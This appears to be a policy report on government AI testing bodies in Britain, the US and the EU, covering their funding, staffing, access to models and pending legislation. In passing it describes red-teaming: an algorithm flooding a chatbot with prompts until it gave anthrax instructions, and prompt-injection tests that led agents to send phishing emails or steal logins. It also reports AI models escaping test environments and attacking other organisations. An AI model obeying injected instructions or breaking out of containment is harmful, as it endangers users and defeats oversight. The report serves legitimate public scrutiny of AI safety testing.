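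### Hiring outsiders

The government put people from outside the civil service in charge. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce and then the institute. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. The institute lists other leaders from Google DeepMind, the University of Oxford and the intelligence agency GCHQ. By 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff.

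An opinion column in Mint, *AI oversight*, says that AISI pays less than the companies it recruits from and that many of its staff took a pay cut to join. Even so, Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical people into government. It cites the Civil Service Commission, which oversees government hiring, on the Commission's support for urgent and specialist recruitment.

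AISI also promises recruits priority access to top models. Few employers outside the AI companies can offer that, so it probably makes up for some of the lower pay. Losing that access would presumably make hiring harder too.

Reorganisation also threatens staffing. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and scrapped DSIT, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister, though, whose office now has its own AI taskforce.

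### Reconciling the budget figures

Press reports give several figures for AISI's funding, and it is easy to count the same money twice. British financial years start in April.

| Announcement | Amount | Years covered |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI taskforce, 2023 | £100 million | Initial funding |
| DSIT research plans, October 2025 | £66 million | 2025/26 |
| Spending Review, June 2025 | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
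| Budget, October 2026 | £120 million extra | Not given |

The £240 million that Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 is AISI's ordinary budget for four years, not extra funding. DSIT (2025) split it into £60 million a year. That would have been a 9% cut from the £66 million a year given on AISI's website, and the budget would then have stayed flat while prices rose. DSIT said the money was meant to maintain current operations, but it was a tight budget for a body whose tests stop being useful within months.

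The October 2026 Budget promised AISI more money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, but doesn't say which years it covers. If the money covers the same four years as the £240 million, AISI will have an average of £90 million a year. If it starts in April 2027 and runs for three years, AISI will have £100 million in each of those years.

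A New York Times feature, republished in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, puts the government's total backing at £360 million, or about $480 million. The feature appears to predate the Budget, so its total presumably includes money from earlier years. The total equals £240 million plus £120 million only by coincidence.

At the same exchange rate, £60 million is about $80 million, close to the $84 million that the Institute for Progress estimated for an "equipped" CAISI. With the new money, AISI would have about $120 million to $133 million a year, well within the range proposed for the much larger CAISI+. But if 100 testers used AI at the rate of OpenAI's median researcher, that use would cost about half of AISI's annual budget at list prices.

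AISI's priority access to public supercomputers covers only part of that need. The institute can use them for its own research and to run open-weight models, but it can't run a closed model there unless the developer provides the weights. It therefore normally has to test closed models on computers that the developer controls.

The Budget also included £100 million for an AI biosecurity laboratory and, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. Together these two bodies get more than AISI's increase, so the government is spreading its AI security work across several bodies. They will probably compete with AISI for some specialists.

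### What AISI produces

AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by July 2026, according to DSIT (2026). It shares much of what it finds privately with developers. In one session that the New York Times watched, four AISI experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. AISI reports such weaknesses to the developer, which tries to fix them and reports back.

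AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that it identified dozens of vulnerabilities before release. Outsiders can't easily judge how serious these were, so the best public evidence comes from cases where a developer confirms the flaw, as OpenAI did with the GPT-5.5 jailbreak.

Governments and security experts also need findings they can use straight away. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the US with access to Anthropic's Mythos model. It published its results six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

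The institute's most reusable product may be Inspect, its free evaluation software. A tester gives Inspect a set of tasks, the tools the model may use and a rule for scoring. The software runs the model and logs what the model does. Anyone with the same tasks and settings can repeat the test, which makes it easier to check another team's result. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the US.

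AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, jailbreaks were taking longer to find, but AISI's experts could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested, and the strength of those safeguards varied widely. A government that looked only at the improvement could easily overlook the weakly protected models.

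### A study of open-weight models

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute examined how long it takes for hacking abilities to reach models that anyone can download. It tested the cyber capabilities of leading open-weight and closed models, then compared each open model with earlier closed models that performed about as well. If an open model released in July matches a closed one released in January, for example, the lag is six months.

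AISI found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

If AISI finds that a new closed model can break into a common kind of network, the owners of those networks may have only four to seven months to strengthen their defenses before an open model can do it too. The developer of a closed model can repair its safeguards or ban a customer who misuses it, but once a model's weights are public, people can remove the safeguards and run the model on their own computers.

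The shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that open models are closer to closed models in ability, because AI progress has also sped up. Suppose the length of task that models can handle doubles every seven months. With an eight-month lag, closed models could then handle tasks about 2.2 times as long as open models could. If the length doubles every 3.6 months, a lag of five and a half months makes that ratio about 2.9. These doubling times come from METR's tasks and may not apply to AISI's cyber tests.

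A saturated test could also make the lag look shorter than it is by hiding the lead of the best closed models. Still, AISI can repeat this study without anyone's permission, because it can test closed models once they are on sale.

### Losing access and getting it back

Computer Weekly reported that developers had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let AISI test models before release, but that in 2024 a committee of MPs raised concerns about reports that AISI could not test some closed models. AISI later secured agreements with the major developers. By August 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, was calling Britain's early access "really, really unique" and saying that only the US had the same, according to ITPro.

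That access proved fragile. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI for pre-release testing, the first time it had left the institute out. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the US had received the model. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

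The White House's request that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold new models from AISI became public later that month. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg. On 12 October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days. AISI later tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before the model's release in November.

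Seventeen days is 40% of a six-week testing period, and developers can release new models in that time. Anthropic and OpenAI both did so on 22 September.

A British law would only partly solve this problem. Parliament could ban companies from selling a model in Britain until AISI had tested it, which would put pressure on a reluctant developer. It would do much less about a reluctant American government, which could tell the developer to wait. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of a legal power of access as one of ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, but also notes that firms based in the US and China build most advanced models.

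Cavanaugh and Camilleri therefore want AISI to rely less on early access. They suggest it turn Inspect into an industry standard and help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. Britain's national accreditation service could then certify the firms that meet them. AISI would need a wider remit to do this, and they warn it not to overstretch its technical staff.

### The narrower remit

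Ministers have so far moved the remit in the other direction. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute in February 2025, he gave it a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science organisation. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes Kyle's promise that the institute's work "won't change", but also says it will not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

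AISI's work changed less than its new name suggests. It still studies how AI could influence people's views and how society can cope with wide adoption, and *Science* published its research on how chatbots persuade people. But dropping bias from its focus was a real loss, because AISI would be an obvious place to check general-purpose models for the kind of bias that went unmeasured for years in the police face search.

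The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, criticised the turn towards defence. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* warned that using frontier models for national security creates its own risks, because the models have cyber vulnerabilities. AISI could also face a conflict of interest if it has to assess a model that its defence partners want to use.

### Whether AISI could serve a regulator

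In its reply to an earlier committee of MPs, the government promised to put AISI on a "statutory footing" and to set binding rules for companies that build the most powerful models, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Even then, the aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions. The minister replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). By July 2026 Narayan was telling Parliament that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

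Critics had doubted the voluntary approach from early on. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that AISI's testing did not provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe. It called for new legal powers and for testing AI, with each sector's regulators, in the settings where people use it.

In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI safety bill and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training and block a release, as Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. At present each developer sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its models meet it, so AISI can measure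 a model's abilities even though no one has decided what result would be too dangerous.

AISI would have to change even if it stayed outside the regulator. A company could challenge a ban in court, so AISI would need to test rival models in comparable ways and defend its margins of error. It would also have to answer to Parliament more readily. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as the same committee was then called, complained that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a meeting.

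AISI's defenders reply that it is useful partly because it lacks power. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes De Zoete as crediting "trusted relationships" for AISI's access. A developer has less to fear from showing an unfinished model to testers who can't fine it or stop the release, and the testers help it find flaws. For a similar reason, American aviation has pilots report their mistakes to NASA rather than to the FAA, which regulates them.

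Some evidence supports this reply, since AISI got access to Mythos in April 2026 without any law requiring it. But nobody knows how much more access a legal power would have brought, and good relations with developers were not enough in September, when the White House objected. In aviation, NASA collects its reports alongside a regulator with full powers, which fits the committee's plan for two separate bodies better than it fits having no regulator. The separation would still need careful rules, because developers would become more guarded if everything they showed AISI went straight to the regulator.

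AISI has no legal power, so it depends on persuading ministers. In late November 2026 its directors warned Prime Minister Burnham in a letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham cited the letter to MPs on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, and AISI published it at his request. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting. Burnham can ask companies to work with AISI on those standards, but no law requires them to.

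## The Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States

CAISI tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers, as AISI does, but with far less money. In 2026 it also lost two directors and stopped publishing reports on the models it tests. Republicans and Democrats in Congress both want to strengthen it, but they haven't agreed on its budget, its place in government or whether testing should be mandatory.

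### The budget

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The 2026 money came out of at least $55 million for AI research and measurement at NIST, CAISI's parent body. Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement that accompanied the spending deal, which gives CAISI "up to" $10 million, so NIST could have given it less.

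The other $45 million pays for the rest of NIST's AI work, which includes a widely used framework for managing AI risks. Quoting the $55 million as CAISI's budget overstates it more than fivefold. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations asked the House to raise funding for both NIST and CAISI, and they distinguished between the two sums.

CAISI also has a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts $5 million of it towards CAISI's 2026 total of about $15 million. A two-year loan is a poor way to fund permanent capacity, especially if CAISI has to repay it. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, proposed an amendment authorising money to reimburse loans but withdrew it, according to the committee.

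The loan explains most of the disagreement over how CAISI's funding compares with AISI's. In July 2026 Transformer reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funds, while in November ABC News put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. At $1.33 to the pound, AISI's £66 million for 2025/26 is about $88 million, or 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million with the loan included. AISI's £60 million for 2026/27 is about $80 million, or eight times CAISI's $10 million appropriation. Neither ratio includes the extra money that the British Budget of October 2026 promised AISI, which would raise its funding to at least $120 million a year, or 12 times CAISI's appropriation.

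### The 2027 request

The Trump administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding from a base of $11 million to $27 million in fiscal 2027, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. In slides from June 2026, however, Gates and Szakal show CAISI growing from $11 million to $28 million.

The extra million seems to cover inflation. NIST's whole AI budget would rise by $17 million, from $56 million to $73 million, but about $0.9 million of that would only cover higher costs for existing work. The slides appear to show the full $17 million as CAISI's increase. The base of $11 million is also $1 million more than Congress set aside, perhaps because NIST added some of its general research money.

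The increase would pay for 34 new posts. NIST expects to fill the equivalent of 25 in the first year, costing about $5 million in pay and benefits. Most of the other $11 million would go to research contracts, outside services, utilities and equipment. The scientists and engineers would earn $143,913 or $169,279, below the $195,200 that the Institute for Progress assumed in its estimate of CAISI's needs. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector.

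With the money, NIST aims to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027, instead of four, and 12 a year from 2029. These targets count only published reports, so they exclude any private testing CAISI does for developers or other agencies.

More money might not lead to more testing straight away. In 2025 NIST had $51 million for AI but committed only $38 million of it, and it had the equivalent of 67 full-time staff for 81 posts. Those figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so they don't show how much of the shortfall was at CAISI.

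AI is the only programme at NIST that the request would expand. Quantum research would lose $29.5 million and biotechnology $20.4 million. NIST's laboratories would get $729.2 million in total, down from $843.9 million in 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved a bill, by 32 votes to 28, that would provide slightly less, $725.4 million (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). If Congress accepts a total that low, any increase for CAISI will have to come from money for other laboratory work.

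The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its funding bills on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms. The two chambers still had to agree on a single bill, so Congress had not yet decided whether to grant CAISI's increase.

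### What CAISI does

CAISI tests American models with their developers' consent, evaluates foreign models and helps NIST write voluntary standards. The planned growth is almost entirely in testing. Only one of the 34 new posts is for a standards architect, and $11 million of the funding increase is for rapid testing of American and foreign systems.

Outsiders can't easily tell how useful the testing of American models has been. Transformer reports that CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. But the published safety documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models lists several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws privately or in classified settings. It may also have found fewer, since it has less than a third of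 AISI's staff.

CAISI's work on foreign models is easier to judge because their developers can't stop the center from publishing. Congress wants this work too, and its 2026 funding deal directs NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*.

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation compared them with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

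One set of tests measured hijacking. Testers gave an AI agent an ordinary task in a simulated environment, hid malicious instructions in the material it had to read, and counted how often it followed those instead of the user's. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as those on the American frontier models. Some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails or stole login details.

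The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's best model also did worse on most measures of ability, with the biggest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. One of the American models cost 35% less on average for similar performance, despite DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap.

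The hijacking result is probably the most useful of these, because a company choosing a model for its agents could act on it immediately. The jailbreak result is less informative about determined attackers, who can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof of American dominance in AI. The measurements could still be right, but his department also promotes American exports, and readers would have more reason to trust its reports if it were equally open about the weaknesses of American models.

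### The upheaval of 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards that company. His replacement resigned after a few months. By November CAISI still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was doing the job alongside his own.

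In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. In August members of Congress began asking about the halt, and in November ABC News reported that CAISI was still not publishing.

CAISI's testing continued much as before during the halt, two people familiar with its work told Transformer in July. But outside researchers could no longer check CAISI's methods, and companies choosing between models could no longer use its results. If the halt continues, NIST will miss its target for 2027 however much money Congress provides.

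CAISI became CAISSI in the autumn. On 12 October CNA carried a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run CAISI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff at the centre to report to it informally.

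### Independence and influence

Critics of the new arrangement fear the White House will change or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make these decisions. Others expect staff who work closer to the president to have more influence and perhaps a bigger budget. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move.

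The administration's response to Anthropic's models in 2026 shows why CAISI's influence matters. The Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable. CAISI had apparently tested the technology only days earlier, and its director had reportedly been briefed on what it could do. Yet CAISI's findings seem to have had little effect. According to Transformer, the outcome depended on a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Being part of NIST had kept CAISI away from politics, but also from the people making the decision.

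Earlier in 2026 the White House had supported CAISI by asking Congress for about two and a half times the center's current funding. In July Kratsios said publicly that it would benefit from more resources. However, if Lutnick did bring in Kratsios and Cairncross in April, they were already helping to run CAISI when publication stopped in June. This doesn't show that either man ordered the halt, but closer White House supervision did not prevent it.

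AISI also moved closer to its head of government in 2026, when it joined the Cabinet Office, and it kept publishing. CAISI could likewise brief the White House first and publish afterwards. As long as CAISI publishes nothing, nobody outside government can tell whether officials follow, ignore or change its findings.

### The routes on offer

| Route | What it would change | Position |
|---|---|---|
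| AI Security and Innovation Act | Gives the centre a basis in law and authorises $20 million a year | Passed committee 29–0 in June 2026; no vote by the full House as of 17 September |
| Obernolte's $100 million | Authorises five times as much | Amendment withdrawn in June |
| Moving the centre | Takes it out of NIST, and perhaps out of the Commerce Department | Under discussion |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Lets developers offer models for review before release | In force |
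| American AI Security Act | Makes review by the National Security Agency compulsory | Introduced on 10 November and sent to two House committees |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, sponsored a $20 million bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. The 16 June version of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would rename CAISI again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and write its existing work into law. Testing would stay voluntary, and the centre would have no power to regulate.

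The bill would help CAISI gain influence by giving its director a place in any interagency White House process on AI policy and letting the director send findings directly to the National Security Council. That would give CAISI some of the access its supporters hope for, without making its staff answer to the White House.

It would do less for openness. The director could choose whether to publish evaluations, but could not release information from a developer without that developer's consent. CAISI could therefore say more about a downloaded Chinese model than about an American one it had tested by agreement. Federal, state and local governments also could not use a developer's information to regulate the activity it concerned. Developers would have less to fear from sharing information, but if it revealed a problem, a regulator would have to discover that problem some other way.

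The center could hire up to 15 experts outside the normal federal pay rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. This might help it compete for a few senior people, though not for a whole testing team. The law would expire five years after it took effect.

The $20 million authorised is twice CAISI's appropriation but at least $7 million less than the administration requested for 2027. According to Transformer, a House rule kept the committee from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

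Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment. He conceded that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needs, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more than $20 million but didn't want a higher figure to endanger the bill. Lofgren said she would have backed the amendment.

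In July, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Obernolte said again that the centre would need close to $100 million. That figure, which would only be an authorisation, is somewhat more than the $84 million the Institute for Progress estimated for an "equipped" CAISI.

Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, State or War (the former Department of Defense). They worry that Commerce's duty to promote economic growth could conflict with safety, much as promoting nuclear power once conflicted with regulating it. The Energy Department has experience with national security and powerful computers, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The War Department buys AI for military use, so it would sometimes test products it wanted to buy.

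The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would take CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license private auditors, and frontier developers would have to hire one, though they could ignore the auditor's recommendations. Obernolte's narrower bill only permits a study of moving the centre within the department. Any move would take up the time of a small staff already disrupted several times in one year.

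Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, created a framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before wider release. Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* reports that the administration's first draft allowed up to 90 days. The government uses classified benchmarks of hacking ability to decide which models qualify, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). CAISI has a role in the testing.

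Thirty days is only enough time to run tests that already exist. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, so a developer that wants to release a model quickly can do so without taking part. Because the framework rests on an executive order, any president can change or end it without Congress.

The American AI Security Act, a bill from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would make reviews compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before releasing them or after modifying them substantially. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, MeriTalk reports.

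The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. But if the government missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead, as drug companies could under the 1938 law. This prevents endless delay, but the safeguard then depends on the government having enough reviewers to finish in time.

Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. The NSA is better placed to judge secret threats, but it would probably publish even less than CAISI does now. It also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it might sometimes prefer exploiting a flaw to having it fixed. The bill covers only some dangers, and CAISI or another body would still have to test for the rest.

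### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that have not become law when the new Congress takes office in January will lapse, and members would have to reintroduce them.

That leaves little time to pass the $20 million bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped to combine several AI bills for a vote in December. If that fails, the unanimous committee vote suggests that a new version could pass the House in 2027, possibly with more money. But Obernolte would be promoting it as a member of the minority party.

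The same deadline applies to the American AI Security Act and to a narrower bill on NIST's AI assessments and agreements, which OurCongress' *H.R. 10180* (2026) lists as still in committee. It also applies to the FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules from the Great American AI Act. Trahan is rewriting that bill to require more incident reporting, along with disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. She may proceed without Obernolte, her Republican co-author.

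Compulsory testing has better prospects in the new Congress than in the old one, but Democrats can't enact it alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, or about 31 votes beyond the Democrats' own in the House and 11 in the Senate. Until Congress enacts a law, CAISI's access to unreleased American models depends on the developers' consent, and the administration decides whether anyone else sees the results.

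## Institutes in other countries and joint testing

The European Commission's AI Office has the compulsory powers that AISI and CAISI lack. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and require changes. Most other institutes are much smaller and pool some of their work in joint tests.

### The AI Office's staff and money

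In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, only about half of them in the two teams that matter most for assessment. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, counts 38 people in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Other teams promote AI in fields such as robotics and health, so the Office both promotes and regulates AI, as the AEC once did with nuclear power.

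The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the EU's 2027 budget. Even if they all went to the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have only 110 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Filling the posts may take a while. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office could hire only EU citizens and that hiring took several months, so some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed but far below what AI companies pay. At least two of its staff left for AISI that year. The post of lead scientific adviser was still empty nine months after applications closed in December 2024. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford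 computer scientist, has since taken it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Transformer also reports a budget of €46.5 million, a figure from the think tank Center for Future Generations, but does not give the years it covers. That is less than half the £100 million that Britain's institute started with, and part of the €46.5 million presumably pays for promoting AI.

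### Buying tests from outside

The Office buys specialist work through a tender worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of its six contracts each cover one kind of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and "sociotechnical" risks. The sixth is for software and computing to test AI agents.

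Under the European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* tender notice, the contractor holds workshops with the AI Office on each risk to describe how AI could cause the harm and what test result should cause concern. The contractor then builds tests that stay private to the Commission, adapts public ones and writes a standard procedure for using them. The Office can also order red teaming or an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous.

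The contracts are small. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, lists four of them, worth between €1.2 million and €2 million each. The €1.8 million weapons contract runs for three years, so it provides about €600,000 a year. That would pay for two people at the Institute for Progress's estimate of what a CAISI employee costs, but six organisations, led by the non-profit FAR.AI, share the work. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announced the award in February 2026. The Office had advertised the tender before August 2025, so choosing a contractor took at least six months.

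One of the six, SecureBio (2026), also has a contract to develop biological tests for CAISI. Using the same supplier may make European and American results easier to compare, but a mistake in its methods could mislead both governments.

### How the Office has used its powers

In late August 2026, the Office started by asking more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, and asking developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, advises the Office. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the Office sent the safety questions on the panel's advice.

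On 6 November the Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. It asked how many such incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A reporting duty therefore can't bring to light incidents that the developer hasn't noticed.

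The AI Act may not cover everything the Office wants to examine. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Under either reading, the Office would have little power over models that developers keep for internal use and contain successfully, which are often the most capable ones.

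By early December the Commission had sent only requests for information. Bloomberg's sources said it planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

The power to evaluate models is also of limited use until the Office can run the tests. In September the Commission was still building secure environments for testing, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 that month, three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). AISI had tested the first Mythos model much sooner without any legal power, though in September Anthropic twice declined to submit a new model to it, ITPro reported.

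Even with full access, the Office has to work with definitions that developers partly write. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public list of such choices so outsiders can compare them. The Office could then ask why one company stopped testing sooner than another, though the list wouldn't force developers to choose well.

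### Smaller institutes, and China

Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget of the new institutes at $10 million, with a few dozen staff each. For 2026, $10 million is better read as a typical budget than as an average, because AISI and CAISI alone have about $95 million. If the network's ten members averaged $10 million, their budgets would total $100 million, leaving $5 million for the other eight.

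These governments have organised the work differently:

- South Korea has an in-house team at a state research institute.
- Japan's institute mainly coordinates ministries and public research bodies.
- Singapore put its institute in a university, and it has become one of the network's most active testers.
- Canada launched its institute with C$50 million over five years, and pays for university research as well as work inside government.
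- India chose a network in which a central office supports projects at universities and other institutions. It is not a member of the international network.
- Kenya has a permanent team with a mandate lasting several years, but no documented computing power of its own for testing.

China, which isn't in the international network either, has several bodies working on AI safety. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance helped lead the report by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Contributors included a government research academy, several universities and companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent. Since 2023, companies have had to file a security assessment with China's internet regulator before offering most chatbots to the public, but much of that assessment concerns forbidden content. Foreigners know much less about how China tests for dangerous capabilities. The report recommends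 such tests before release wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

### How a joint test works

By October 2026 the international network had published three joint tests, covering a 2024 pilot and two exercises in 2025. The multilingual test of February 2025 shows how institutes divide the work:

1. The institutes discussed which kinds of harm to cover. Singapore turned these into a scoring guide and wrote the software that calculated the results.
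2. Japan's institute translated the prompts into ten languages, and others checked some of the translations.
3. Singapore put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models on its own platform.
4. A language model scored the answers, and people who knew each language checked the scores.
5. Several institutes wrote up the results for their own languages. Singapore led the overall analysis, and the network published the report.

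The human check was essential because automated and human judgments differed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. In the July 2025 test of AI agents, the rate of disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on which model did the scoring, and was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government that relied on another country's automated scores could badly misjudge how a model behaves in its own language.

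For their November 2026 study, Adan and colleagues recorded what each institute did in the three exercises. The pilot's report names only the three institutes that led the pilot. "Language work" in the table means translating test material, or checking and analysing answers in a particular language.

| Institute | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and cyber attacks, February 2025 | AI agents, July 2025 |
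|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
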